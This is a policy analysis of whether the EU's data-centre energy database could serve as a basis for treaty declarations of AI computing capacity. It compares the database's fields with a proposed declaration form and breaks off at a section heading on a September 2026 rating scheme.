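# Using data-centre energy reporting as a basis for treaty declarations of AI computing capacity

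## Background: energy reporting and compute treaties

In a compute declaration, a state tells a treaty body which AI chips are on its territory, where they are and who runs them. No treaty in force requires one, but several governments require data centres to report their energy use. The largest such scheme, the European Union's database on data centres, covers sites with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment. These reports are worth examining as a basis for a treaty on AI computing because they already link computing equipment to particular buildings, and AI chips are housed in the same kind of building.

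### Data centres and their electricity

A data centre is one or more buildings full of computers that serve people elsewhere. It may hold a bank's records, stream films or train an AI model, and data centres with these different uses can look much alike from the street. A data centre contains servers (the machines that calculate), storage devices and network equipment, along with the transformers, batteries, back-up generators and cooling that keep them running. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling must run whenever they do.

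Data centres worldwide use about 415 terawatt-hours a year, or 1.5% of all electricity, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by the European Commission. That is an average draw of about 47 gigawatts. The agency projects 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, mostly because of AI chips. Data centres already use around 3% of the EU's electricity, according to *Energy-Efficient Data Centres* (2026), a study by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border and security databases. Energy ministries started asking data centres to report their energy use because of this growth, not because of AI treaties.

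The numbers they ask for are easy to mix up, because some measure power and others energy. Power is a rate, in kilowatts. Energy is what accumulates when that rate runs for some time, in kilowatt-hours. The standard definitions in Europe come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which sets the rules for the EU database:

- *Installed IT power demand* is the sum of the nominal power, in kW, of the servers, storage and network equipment installed in the computer rooms. Nominal power is roughly what the label on the machine gives.
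- *Total energy consumption* is everything the site takes in over the year, including fuel for the generators and for cooling. Operators measure it where the supply enters the site.
- *IT energy consumption* is the part that goes to the computing equipment. Operators normally measure it at the uninterruptible power supply, the battery-backed unit that carries the servers through an outage.
- *Power usage effectiveness*, or PUE, is total energy divided by IT energy. A site that takes in 73.6 GWh and passes 61.3 GWh to its computers has a PUE of 1.2.

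Suppose that site has 1,000 servers with a nominal power of 10 kW each, so its installed IT power demand is 10,000 kW, or 10 MW. If the servers ran at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year, they would use 87.6 GWh. The meter shows 61.3 GWh, an average draw of 7 MW, or about 70% of nominal power. The installed figure is more useful for assessing capacity because it includes idle chips, which add very little to the energy figure. The energy figure is harder to falsify, though, because it comes from a meter and an electricity supplier has probably billed for it.

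PUE is the most widely quoted of these measures, but it may be the least informative for a treaty because it measures only the building's energy overhead. A payroll department's data centre and an AI laboratory's can both report a PUE of 1.2. However, an inspector who knows only a site's total energy consumption can divide it by a plausible PUE to get a fair estimate of what the computers used.

### Accelerators, interconnects and clusters

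An ordinary processor runs a few streams of varied instructions quickly, while an accelerator, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), does a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. An AI model can be treated here as a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training the model (adjusting the parameters until its output is good) and using it both consist almost entirely of these multiplications and additions.

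One reason training takes many accelerators is that a single one would take too long. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip whose speed is the usual unit for comparing others, performs at best about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Real runs get perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, one H100 would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 7,900 years, for a training run of 10^26 operations, a round number for a large model. A hundred thousand H100s at the same efficiency would need 29 days.

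Memory is the other reason that training a large model takes many chips. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter: the parameter itself, the correction calculated from the latest data, and some running averages. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storage alone takes at least 200 of them.

Chips that train a model together must exchange data constantly. In the usual arrangement, each group of chips processes its own slice of the data and computes a set of corrections to the model's parameters. The groups then combine their corrections and update the parameters before the next step begins. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of corrections is 2 terabytes. Sending it once over a single line of 10 gigabits per second, a good connection for an office, takes about 27 minutes. Over a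 run of 100,000 steps, these transfers alone would take about five years. Accelerators working on one task are therefore joined by an interconnect, a dense network of fast, expensive links. A set of accelerators joined in this way is called a cluster.

It follows that a chip count alone can mislead. Ten thousand accelerators on one interconnect can train a large model, while ten thousand in separate servers are better suited to answering users' questions, because a single server, or a few, can often run a finished model. A site's connection to the outside world settles nothing either way, since the traffic that matters for training stays inside the building. (None of this is a law of nature. Researchers have trained models over slower links by combining the corrections less often, and the better such methods get, the less an interconnect tells an inspector.)

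### Who runs the machines

The European rules sort data centres by who controls the equipment. In an enterprise data centre, a company runs the whole site solely to meet its own computing needs. In a colocation data centre, the operator sells space, power, cooling and security to one or more customers, called tenants, who install and manage their own servers. In a co-hosting data centre, the operator also owns or manages the servers, and customers run their own software on them, which is roughly what people mean by renting from the cloud.

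These differences matter a good deal for a compute declaration. An enterprise operator knows what chips it has and what they are doing. A co-hosting operator knows what chips it has and who is paying for them, but may not know what the customers are computing. A colocation operator can read the power meter on a tenant's racks, but may not know what equipment they contain. Because "one or more customers" includes a single customer, a giant building that one AI company leases and fills with its own accelerators counts as colocation, and the landlord has the duty to report.

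The categories also fit AI companies imperfectly. A developer that trains models in its own building and sells access to them uses the same machines for itself and its customers. Whether this still meets the "sole purpose" test is debatable, and the drafters of energy rules had little reason to address the question.

### Why treaty proposals count chips

The case for declaring computing capacity rather than AI models or algorithms is that chips are easier to track. Anyone can copy a model file to a drive, and researchers take their knowledge of algorithms from job to job. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and find again the next year, and a few highly specialised factories make the advanced ones. Large clusters also need power on a scale that is hard to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the cluster of 100,000 in the example above needs up to 70 MW for the accelerators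 alone, plus power for the other server parts, the network and the cooling. The site therefore needs a substation, cooling plant and service from a utility.

Verification matters because a country that slows its AI development on its own has no assurance that its rival is doing the same. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an overview for readers outside the field, begins with this problem and then describes methods of checking, some that a state can use alone and some that need the other side's cooperation. A declaration is a cooperative method. It proves nothing by itself, but it gives inspectors and intelligence services a specific claim to test.

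There are objections to basing a treaty on chip counts. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, so a number of chips that looked harmless when a treaty was signed may not stay harmless. Most accelerators are used for work that a treaty would have no reason to limit. And although chips can be counted, it doesn't follow that anyone has counted them. In December 2026 members of the US Congress questioned Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed his earlier statement that he had counted every chip shipped to China. If Nvidia and US legislators can disagree about where a batch of chips went, sales records are a weak foundation for a treaty, and there is a case for collecting information from the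 data centres where chips end up.

### Why energy reporting looks like a start

European law already requires data centre operators to report energy use by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year. They file a separate report for each data centre, even when several share a campus. They must also keep a record of their meters and measurement points for at least ten years, which would help auditors. The European Commission has published a user manual, a guide for reporters and a list of national contact points, and it runs a public dashboard of the totals. A new treaty body would need years and funding to build the same coverage from scratch.

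Because data centres report yearly, a cluster that starts up in January 2027 first appears in a report due in May 2028. That delay of about 16 months is tolerable for energy policy but long for a treaty about AI.

Whether a government can use energy data for treaty declarations also depends on whether the data comes from an energy registry or a statistical survey. An energy registry is an administrative database in which named data centres must report energy data to a public authority. Officials can open the record of one site and act on it. A statistics body may ask the same companies nearly the same questions in a survey, but it is normally allowed to use the answers only to produce statistics. Companies answer frankly because they have that promise. A statistics office would break it by passing on one firm's return so that a government could declare the firm's chips to foreign states.

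The EU database is a registry. The Commission can see every site's figures, and each member state can see those for its own territory, but both must keep them confidential and publish only totals and averages. The rules also let statisticians reuse the aggregated data, so registry data can easily be used for statistics. Using survey data for a declaration that names sites, however, would require a change in the law in most countries. Whether a country has a registry or only a survey therefore largely determines whether its energy reporting can support treaty declarations.

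### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments discussed AI agreements more in the second half of 2026 than ever before, but the talks did not get as far as chip counts. In July, 29 countries, including China, Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. China describes the organization's purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance in AI (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*), a goal that commits the signatories to little.

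After a summit in September, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a line of communication for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

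Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said that both leaders want a human involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is a rule about conduct, so an inventory of hardware would not show whether either side was keeping it. The same week, Washington tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The two governments most relevant to a compute treaty therefore already treat chips as strategic goods and computing capacity as a measure of strength, but the US restrictions give China a reason to be wary of telling the United States how much capacity it has. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

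Proposals at the United Nations have been bolder. In September more than 20 countries and the EU, led by Finland and Norway, signed a declaration calling for binding international oversight of frontier models, the most capable AI models. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reported that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He thought it too late to call for a halt. A framework convention sets out principles and institutions first and leaves much of the detail for later, though the one on climate change does require its members to submit inventories of their emissions. Balakrishnan also mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check what states declare about their nuclear material. Either model could include a compute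 declaration, though he did not propose one. On 24 November Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a global framework for managing AI risks within twelve months.

Domestic law may require companies to report their computing capacity before a treaty does. On 4 December, three bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress or in draft, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Only the draft SAFE AI Act bears on computing capacity. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the first to deal directly with the pace of development. It would let the government's AI standards centre make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to frontier development. Computing power is the most measurable of those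 inputs, and a regulator that limited it would want to know how much each company had. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so it is too early to plan around it.

If negotiators come to want compute declarations, they will probably want them quickly, and energy reporting forms will be among the few tools already available. They will then need to know which parts of a declaration existing energy reporting can supply and what it would take to add the rest.

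## What a treaty compute declaration has to contain

There is no official form for a compute declaration, so the fields have to come from published proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the available technology, puts these at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. Most of them rely on tools that nobody can yet supply at the necessary quality, such as meters built into chips or cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. A declaration needs only people who count chips and write down the result, which may be why it turns up almost everywhere. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found a registry of chip locations in seven. (They credit none to the eighth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists chip registries among its tools.)

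The most complete text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and supervise those above 10^22. Each state would bring its clusters into declared facilities and give the coalition's technical body a register of them. The register must list the location, type and quantity of the AI chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and their interconnects.

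That list omits the owner, operator, user and planned additions. The omission makes sense in this treaty because inspectors would have continuous access to the declared sites, the technical body would have to approve every transfer of chips, and the coalition could cap chip production. A treaty that relied on declarations and occasional visits would need more detailed declarations, and two other reports from 2025 supply most of what is missing.

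### How large a cluster has to be

Scher and colleagues define a covered cluster as any set of chips with a combined speed of more than 16 H100-equivalents or more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 GB). One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single H100, which the draft puts at 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if their owner has networked them to work together. H100s commonly come eight to a server, so a building needs three such servers to contain a covered cluster.

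The number 16 follows from the training limits. At 8-bit precision, which doubles an H100's speed, and at half the theoretical maximum, an undeclared set of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the supervised range at 10^22 operations and two years to reach the banned range at 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would reach the threshold by accident. The drafters concede that the threshold would be hard to enforce. They expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become difficult below 100.

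*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report written mostly by RAND researchers, starts from much larger clusters. It covers AI development and deployment that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Baker, Kulp and colleagues add that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical, and they leave the exact figure to policymakers. They count chips spread over many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them.

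The one national precedent for a cluster threshold is President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order directed the US Commerce Department to make companies report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, the order covered machines in a single data centre, joined by networking of more than 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. That is equivalent to about 101,000 H100 chips, or half as many at 8-bit precision (the order did not fix the precision). In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, covered activities planned for the next six months, and raised the networking figure to 300 Gbit/s. The bureau had not made the rule final when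 the order was revoked, and the rule never took effect.

The highest of these thresholds is more than 6,000 times the lowest, largely because they serve different purposes. The US government wanted information about the few largest clusters and was not limiting them, whereas a ban on training runs of 10^24 operations has to cover anyone who could carry one out.

Researchers also disagree about how well scattered chips can work together. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately makes the worst-case assumption that developers will be able to train large models across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, small data centres need governing as well as large ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024)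 raises the concern that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. It adds that a ban would push violators towards this method, because anyone looking for violations would check large single sites first.

A fixed threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability threefold each year. At that rate, a threshold of 101,000 H100-equivalents would have to fall to 16 within about eight years to keep covering models of the same ability. They propose banning the research that produces these improvements. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced systems while societies prepare defences, so their threshold can rise with the industry. Negotiators who reject a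 research ban will find it hard to defend a low fixed threshold for long.

A low threshold also produces declarations that are hard to check from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite surveillance is reliable only for sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. By the same rough ratio, the European database's floor of 500 kW corresponds to about 500 H100-equivalents. That is well below any threshold considered by Baker's group or in the US order, but about thirty times the threshold in the institute's draft.

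### What a verifier does with each field

**Location** comes first because every physical check depends on it. A verifier compares the declared address with satellite images and the site's electricity supply, then decides where to send inspectors. Location is also what outsiders most often lack. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their corporate owners, but whose catalogue of data centres accounted for only 15% of the chips. The catalogue was limited to very large sites, so a fuller search would locate more chips, and a registry of buildings could also help.

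Armed forces are likely to object to the location field. Harack and colleagues describe two alternatives. A state could give a less precise position, or it could take public responsibility for a chip and accept challenge inspections without saying where the chip normally is. Baker and colleagues are less worried, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though the information could have been used for targeting. That precedent is less reassuring for a military computer room that no foreign government knows about than for a large data centre that a satellite would find anyway.

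**Accelerator models and counts** let a verifier work out a site's capacity and check it by inspecting the racks. Asking only for a total in H100-equivalents would be a mistake, because an inspector can't see operations per second and the total omits other properties, such as memory. Nvidia's H200 calculates as fast as an H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. Two eight-chip H100 servers therefore fall outside the institute's definition, while two eight-chip H200 servers are covered because their memory totals 2,256 GB.

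The form also needs an agreed list of which chip models to count. The institute's draft includes chips not designed for AI if someone could effectively repurpose them, and leaves the precise definition to an annex. Harack and colleagues describe progressively broader options: counting only the newest AI chips, adding older ones, and then adding consumer graphics cards, which would make the number of chips enormous. A list of named models, which the treaty body can extend, seems the only version that a data centre manager could fill in without legal advice.

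The declaration should also count chips that are switched off, in storage or broken. Under the institute's draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction. Without this rule, a state could hide chips by writing them off as broken.

Without **serial numbers**, inspectors who count 1,000 chips at one site in March and 1,000 at another in April can't tell whether they saw 2,000 chips or the same 1,000 twice. Harack and colleagues treat a robust identifier as a basic requirement of a chip registry. For automatic checks over the internet, the identifier would have to be a secret key inside the chip. For in-person inspections, they think adhesive glitter and photographs might be enough, because the glitter settles in a random pattern that is very hard to copy. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of individual chips helpful but not strictly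 necessary. Inspectors can record identifiers on their first visit, so a treaty could start without serial numbers in the declarations.

A verifier can use details of the **interconnect** to work out which chips can train a model together. The networking test narrows one of the two numerical definitions and widens the other. The US order covered only machines that were in one data centre, had fast networking and exceeded the speed threshold, so a company could have stayed outside the definition by splitting a cluster between two buildings. In the institute's draft, the location and networking tests are alternatives. Chips in the same building count even if they aren't connected, and the 25 Gbit/s test adds chips elsewhere that share a fast enough link.

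The form should therefore ask about links inside the cluster and links to other sites. Scher and Thiergart show why links to other sites matter by describing a possible group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow one to everything else. The slow connection carries enough data to answer users' questions in text, but not enough for the group to take part efficiently in a larger training run. A treaty might well allow such groups to operate with less supervision if their owners declare the links and an inspector checks the cables.

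The names of the **owner and operator** matter most where the treaty counts a company's chips across several sites, as Baker's group do. A company with 900 accelerators in each of five buildings has 4,500, but a register arranged by building would show only five small sites. The names also let a verifier compare the declaration with sales records and know whom to question when the two disagree. The relevant operator is whoever runs the accelerators, which in a colocation data centre is the tenant.

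**Main users** are the customers who rent most of the capacity. Baker and colleagues would have organisations declare both what large clusters they own and how they use them. Declaring use is far more intrusive, since it would include training data, code and the models themselves, which Baker and colleagues would protect with technology that checks the data without revealing them. A list of customers' names is much less sensitive, although cloud companies will be reluctant to hand it over. The list would mainly help the treaty body decide whether the cloud company or its customer broke the rules when a banned training run is found in a rented cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting duties could also help settle this, because a company that should have noticed a violation and didn't report it is probably complicit.

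**Planned additions** give verifiers warning of growth. A verifier who sees a new hall being built beside a declared cluster can look up its purpose before anyone raises an alarm, and can schedule an inspection for when the chips arrive. The institute's draft omits this field because it has new chips tracked from the factory to the data centre. Most other treaties would probably need it. The six-month horizon in the abandoned US rule is reasonable, since companies order chips and power well ahead.

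Each entry needs the **dates** of the count and of the last change, because accelerators can move between counts. Suppose a company moves 2,000 accelerators in March from a site that its government counted in February to one that it counts in April. Both counts are accurate, but the national total is 2,000 too high. If the company moves them in the opposite direction, neither count includes them.

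None of the definitions above includes electricity figures, and Baker and colleagues argue against basing the accounting on power because electricity has so many other uses. Harack and colleagues see a narrower role for it, since even coarse information about electricity supply can expose data centres that a state left out, while revealing very little about what the computers are doing. They warn, though, that a detailed map of the grid is a military secret. In a declaration, power figures are best used to check the chip count.

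### When a state has to declare

An *initial declaration* records what exists when the treaty takes effect. A *periodic update* revises the whole record at fixed intervals, and a *notice of change* reports a particular event, such as a shipment of chips, before or soon after it happens. The institute's draft includes all three. States would submit the register within 120 days of entry into force, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

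The initial declaration has to be the most thorough, because any chips it misses may never be accounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to come under control through declarations made on entry. If the parties also track every newly made chip from then on, they need to search for hidden chips only once.

Even so, 120 days is ambitious for clusters as small as 17 H100s, and the institute's appendix gives a slower timetable that doesn't quite match. Under that timetable, authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, with the rest taking up to two years. The slower timetable is more believable, and little is lost by following it, because a few large sites hold most of the world's AI chips.

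The institute proposes updating declarations every 90 days, while Baker's group leave the interval to the parties. Harack and colleagues explain why the parties will bargain over this. The state doing the checking wants recent information so that a violation can't continue for long, but the state being checked may prefer a delay because older information is less dangerous to reveal.

Under the institute's assumptions about chip speed, one H100 would need about 11,700 days to perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty. A cluster of 130 would need 90 days, so anything larger could start and finish a banned run between two quarterly updates. With yearly updates, 32 H100s would be enough. If a cluster can run for 16 months before it first appears in a report, as under the European timetable, 24 are enough. Even a 14-day delay would be long enough for a cluster of about 835, which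 is one reason the draft requires notice before the chips move.

An annual form is therefore too slow to enforce a limit of this kind. It would also be poor at policing the larger projects that concern Baker's group, since a run that lasts several months can begin and end between two reports. An annual form does suit an earlier, less demanding stage of diplomacy. The institute's researchers imagine that, before any ban, the United States and China would exchange confidential disclosures once a year about their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the locations and capacities of the data centres. A yearly report is also adequate for facts that seldom change, such as a site's address.

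An annual energy registry would help a government prepare its initial declaration mainly by identifying the sites to contact. Under the European timetable, the newest complete set of figures describes a year that ended between four and a half and sixteen and a half months earlier, so the government would have to send every site a one-off request for current figures. Notices of change need a separate legal duty triggered by the change itself, which no adjustment to a yearly deadline can provide.

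### The target form

The form below is for a treaty with inspections but no permanent inspectors. A field is essential if a verifier needs it to find a cluster or to tell whether the cluster exceeds the treaty's threshold.

| Field | What the state enters | Status | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site location | Address or coordinates of each building | Essential | Initial declaration; notice before a move |
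| Accelerator models and counts | Number of each named model, including idle, stored and broken chips | Essential | Initial declaration; every update; notice before a transfer |
| Interconnect | Which accelerators form one cluster; speed of the links between servers and to other sites | Essential | Initial declaration; every update; notice of a rebuild |
| Owner and operator | Legal names of those who own and run the accelerators, with any parent company | Essential | Initial declaration; notice of a change |
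| Dates | Date of the count and of the last change | Essential | With every entry |
| Serial numbers | Unique identifier of each accelerator | Useful | First inspection; notice before a transfer |
| Main users | Names of the largest customers and their rough share of capacity | Useful | Every update |
| Planned additions | Models, numbers and expected dates for the next six months | Useful | Every update |
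| Power | Installed IT power demand and yearly energy use | Useful | Yearly |

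## What the EU database on data centres collects

The European database fully covers only one field of the treaty form, power, which would be useful to a treaty body but not essential. Of the five essential fields, it partly covers three (location, owner and operator, and dates) and has nothing on the other two (accelerators and interconnects). An operator could fill some of these gaps in a minute, but others would need a new kind of record.

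### How a report reaches the database

The legal basis for the database is Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive, a 2023 EU law. A directive binds governments, so Article 12 requires member states to make the owners and operators of data centres publish information about the centres' energy performance. The European Commission's 2024 delegated regulation sets the detailed rules and binds companies directly. It requires operators, but not owners, to report on every data centre with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kW.

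The first reporting deadline was 15 September 2024, and since 2025 it has been 15 May each year. If a site opened during the calendar year that a report covers, the operator reports only on the period since the opening and states that period. For example, the first report for a hall that opened on 1 October covers three months of energy use. An official who overlooked the stated period and spread that energy use over twelve months would get a quarter of the true average power draw.

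If the member state has set up a national reporting scheme, operators report to it and the national authority passes the data on to the European database. Otherwise, operators enter the data in the European database themselves, through a web form or a direct link between computer systems. A government that has to prepare a compute declaration is better off with a national scheme, because it has its own copy of the data and staff who already deal with the operators. If operators report directly to the European database, the government depends on access to the Commission's copy.

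An entry describes one data centre, which can be a single building or what the regulation calls a group of structures. A company with five halls on the same plot can apparently report them as a single group, with one total for power and one for floor area. The treaty form lists each building separately because an inspector who finds four halls under a single entry cannot tell whether there should be a fifth.

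### The site, its operator and the missing tenants

Under Annex I of the regulation, operators report the data centre's name and its location, given as a Local Administrative Unit code, the EU statistics office's code for a municipality. In a small town the code is nearly as good as an address, because a building with its own substation and rows of cooling units is easy to find, but Frankfurt has dozens of data centres under a single code. The database therefore supplies only part of the location a treaty declaration would need. The rest is a street address, which every operator knows.

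Operators must give the database the names and contact details of both the owner and the operator of a data centre. Many people understandably believe that it does not record who runs a data centre, because the public has seen only national and EU totals, which do not show what the individual records contain.

The database does lack the names of tenants. How much this matters depends on the type of site:

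- For an enterprise data centre, the database names whoever runs the machines, and only the parent company is missing.
- For a co-hosting data centre, it names whoever runs the accelerators but not the main users.
- For a colocation data centre, it names only the landlord. The companies that own and run the accelerators appear nowhere.

The regulation defines a "colocation customer", its term for a tenant, but there is no field for naming one. It also allows landlords to collect figures from their tenants through an anonymous internal system. A landlord knows from its contracts who the tenants are, but it may receive their technical data with the names already removed.

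In the database, "owner" means the owner of the data centre, which could be a property fund that owns no servers, whereas in the treaty form it means the owner of the accelerators. Copying the name from the database to the treaty form would therefore sometimes declare a property fund as the owner of another company's AI cluster.

Operators also report whether a site is mainly an enterprise, colocation or co-hosting data centre, and whether a colocation site also offers co-hosting or vice versa. Before sending any requests, a treaty office can use the type field to sort the whole register and work out whom to contact for chip counts. It can ask enterprise and co-hosting operators directly, but it has to ask colocation operators for a list of tenants first and then write to each tenant.

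The last items in Annex I are the month the site started work and its level of redundancy, meaning how much spare power and cooling equipment it has. The start date can't replace the dates in the treaty form, which are those of the latest count and the latest change, because a building that opened in 2012 may have received its first accelerators last spring. Redundancy is weak evidence of the type of work, since a training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, while a bank's payment system has to keep running. Many AI sites have full back-up anyway, so redundancy is not a reliable way to identify them.

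### Power, energy and capacity

Annex II lists 24 indicators. Eleven cover power, energy, floor area, computing and storage capacity, and data traffic. The other thirteen cover water, cooling, waste heat, renewable energy and services to the electricity grid, and are almost irrelevant to a compute declaration. Waste-heat temperature may be a partial exception, because many recent accelerators need liquid cooling, and liquid-cooled racks tend to give off warmer heat than air-cooled ones.

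**Installed IT power demand** is the most valuable indicator, but operators whose equipment changed during the year report a time-weighted average, which can be far below year-end capacity at sites that grow quickly. If a company runs 10 MW of equipment from January to September and switches on another 40 MW on 1 October, its average for the year is 10 × 9/12 + 50 × 3/12 = 20 MW. The site ends the year with 50 MW, but the figure the Commission receives the following May is 20 MW. AI sites are the most likely to grow like this, so the understatement will be worst where a treaty body most needs accurate figures.

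Operators who can't work out the installed figure may give the rated load instead, which is the most that the building's power and cooling systems can support. In a half-empty hall, the rated load might be 20 MW when the machines add up to 8 MW. Operators must indicate which figure they used, and anyone comparing two sites should check this first. Operators have to report only one figure, though a verifier would like to have both, since the difference between them is the room left for more chips.

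**Energy** is reported as two main figures, the total for the site and the part used by the computing equipment. Operators measure energy from back-up generators separately. The energy figures are a useful check on the power figure, but they would not reveal the jump to 50 MW in the example above, because the averaging affects both in the same way. Running at 70% of nominal power, the 50 MW of equipment would use about 77 GWh in the last three months, yet the year's IT energy would come to about 123 GWh, the same as 20 MW running at 70% all year. A much larger total would have given an official reason to ask when the new machines arrived. Detecting the jump would require monthly meter readings.

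The database also collects two figures for **floor area**, one for the whole data centre and one for its computer rooms. The treaty form includes neither, but dividing the installed power by the computer room area gives the power density. A site with 10 MW in 10,000 square metres of computer rooms has 1 kW per square metre, while one with the same power in 1,500 square metres has 6.7 kW per square metre. Accelerators draw far more power per rack than ordinary servers do, so a treaty office with limited staff could sensibly contact the densest sites first.

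The **server capacity indicator** is the sum of benchmark scores for a site's servers. The benchmark was designed around ordinary processors and provides little information about accelerators, so the indicator is less useful for a treaty than its name suggests. A companion field gives storage in petabytes. Operators must cover at least the equipment installed since the regulation entered into force in June 2024, and estimate what share of the computer room floor their figure covers.

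These capacity figures describe the equipment in place on 31 December, unlike the power figure, which is an average. For the growing site, the capacity field would describe 50 MW of machines and the power field 20 MW, so an analyst who divided one by the other would overstate the computing capacity per kilowatt by a factor of 2.5. (The regulation's wording is "31 December of the reporting year", which taken literally is seven months after the report is due. The drafters must have meant the year that the report covers.)

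The four **traffic** indicators are incoming and outgoing bandwidth, in gigabytes per second, and the amounts of data that entered and left over the year, in exabytes. They cover the site's external connections but not the interconnect inside a cluster. They do put a rough ceiling on the speed of links to other sites, which the treaty form also covers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets a threshold of 25 Gbit/s for such links, or about 3.1 gigabytes per second. A site that reports an average outgoing bandwidth of 2 gigabytes per second can't have had a link that fast all year, provided its operator counted private lines. Large commercial data centres usually have far more bandwidth than that, so this test would rule out such a link at few of the sites that matter.

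Put together, the comparison with the treaty form looks like this:

| Treaty field | Status in treaty form | What the European database holds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site location | Essential | Site name and municipality code; no street address | Partly supplied |
| Accelerator models and counts | Essential | Nothing; the power and server capacity fields don't identify chips | Absent |
| Interconnect | Essential | Nothing on links inside a cluster; total outside bandwidth | Absent |
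| Owner and operator | Essential | Owner and operator of the site, with contacts; no tenants or parent companies | Partly supplied |
| Dates | Essential | Month of opening and year covered; capacity fields as of 31 December | Partly supplied |
| Serial numbers | Useful | Nothing | Absent |
| Main users | Useful | Nothing | Absent |
| Planned additions | Useful | Nothing | Absent |
| Power | Useful | Installed IT power demand, total energy and IT energy | Supplied |

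A government could therefore use the database to get a list of sites, an idea of which are large and dense, and a contact at each, but it would have to collect the chip data itself.

### Who can see the records

Only the Commission can open every site's record. The French government, for example, can't look up a German data centre. This hardly matters when a state prepares its own declaration, but it matters if the treaty counts a company's chips across several sites. A company with 3 MW in each of five countries looks small to each government, and only the Commission could add up the 15 MW.

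The regulation classes individual records as confidential because they affect the operators' commercial interests. Authorities can refuse requests on that ground under the EU's laws on access to documents and environmental information, so a journalist or foreign verifier who asked for a particular site's records would almost certainly get nothing. Whether the governments that hold the records may use them for a treaty is a separate legal question.

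The public gets figures for each member state and for the EU as a whole. They include the number of data centres that reported, how many fall into each size band, their total installed IT power demand, and their total energy and water use. They also include averages for PUE and a few other ratios, broken down by type and size of site. The Commission withholds national averages for any category with fewer than three data centres, so that nobody can work out one site's performance. The regulation sets no such minimum for the national totals, so in a country where two data centres report, each operator could subtract its own power demand from the total and learn its competitor's.

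A foreign verifier could use these totals as a crude test of a state's declaration. If a state declared AI sites with 900 MW of equipment but its published total for all data centres was 600 MW, it would need to explain the discrepancy, which might simply reflect growth during the year. The verifier couldn't use the totals to detect under-declaration, because a published total of 2,000 MW is compatible with almost any lower declaration if the rest could be ordinary servers.

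The size bands in the public figures are also of little help, because the top band starts at 10 MW and so covers both medium-sized commercial sites and gigawatt campuses.

### The rating scheme of September 2026

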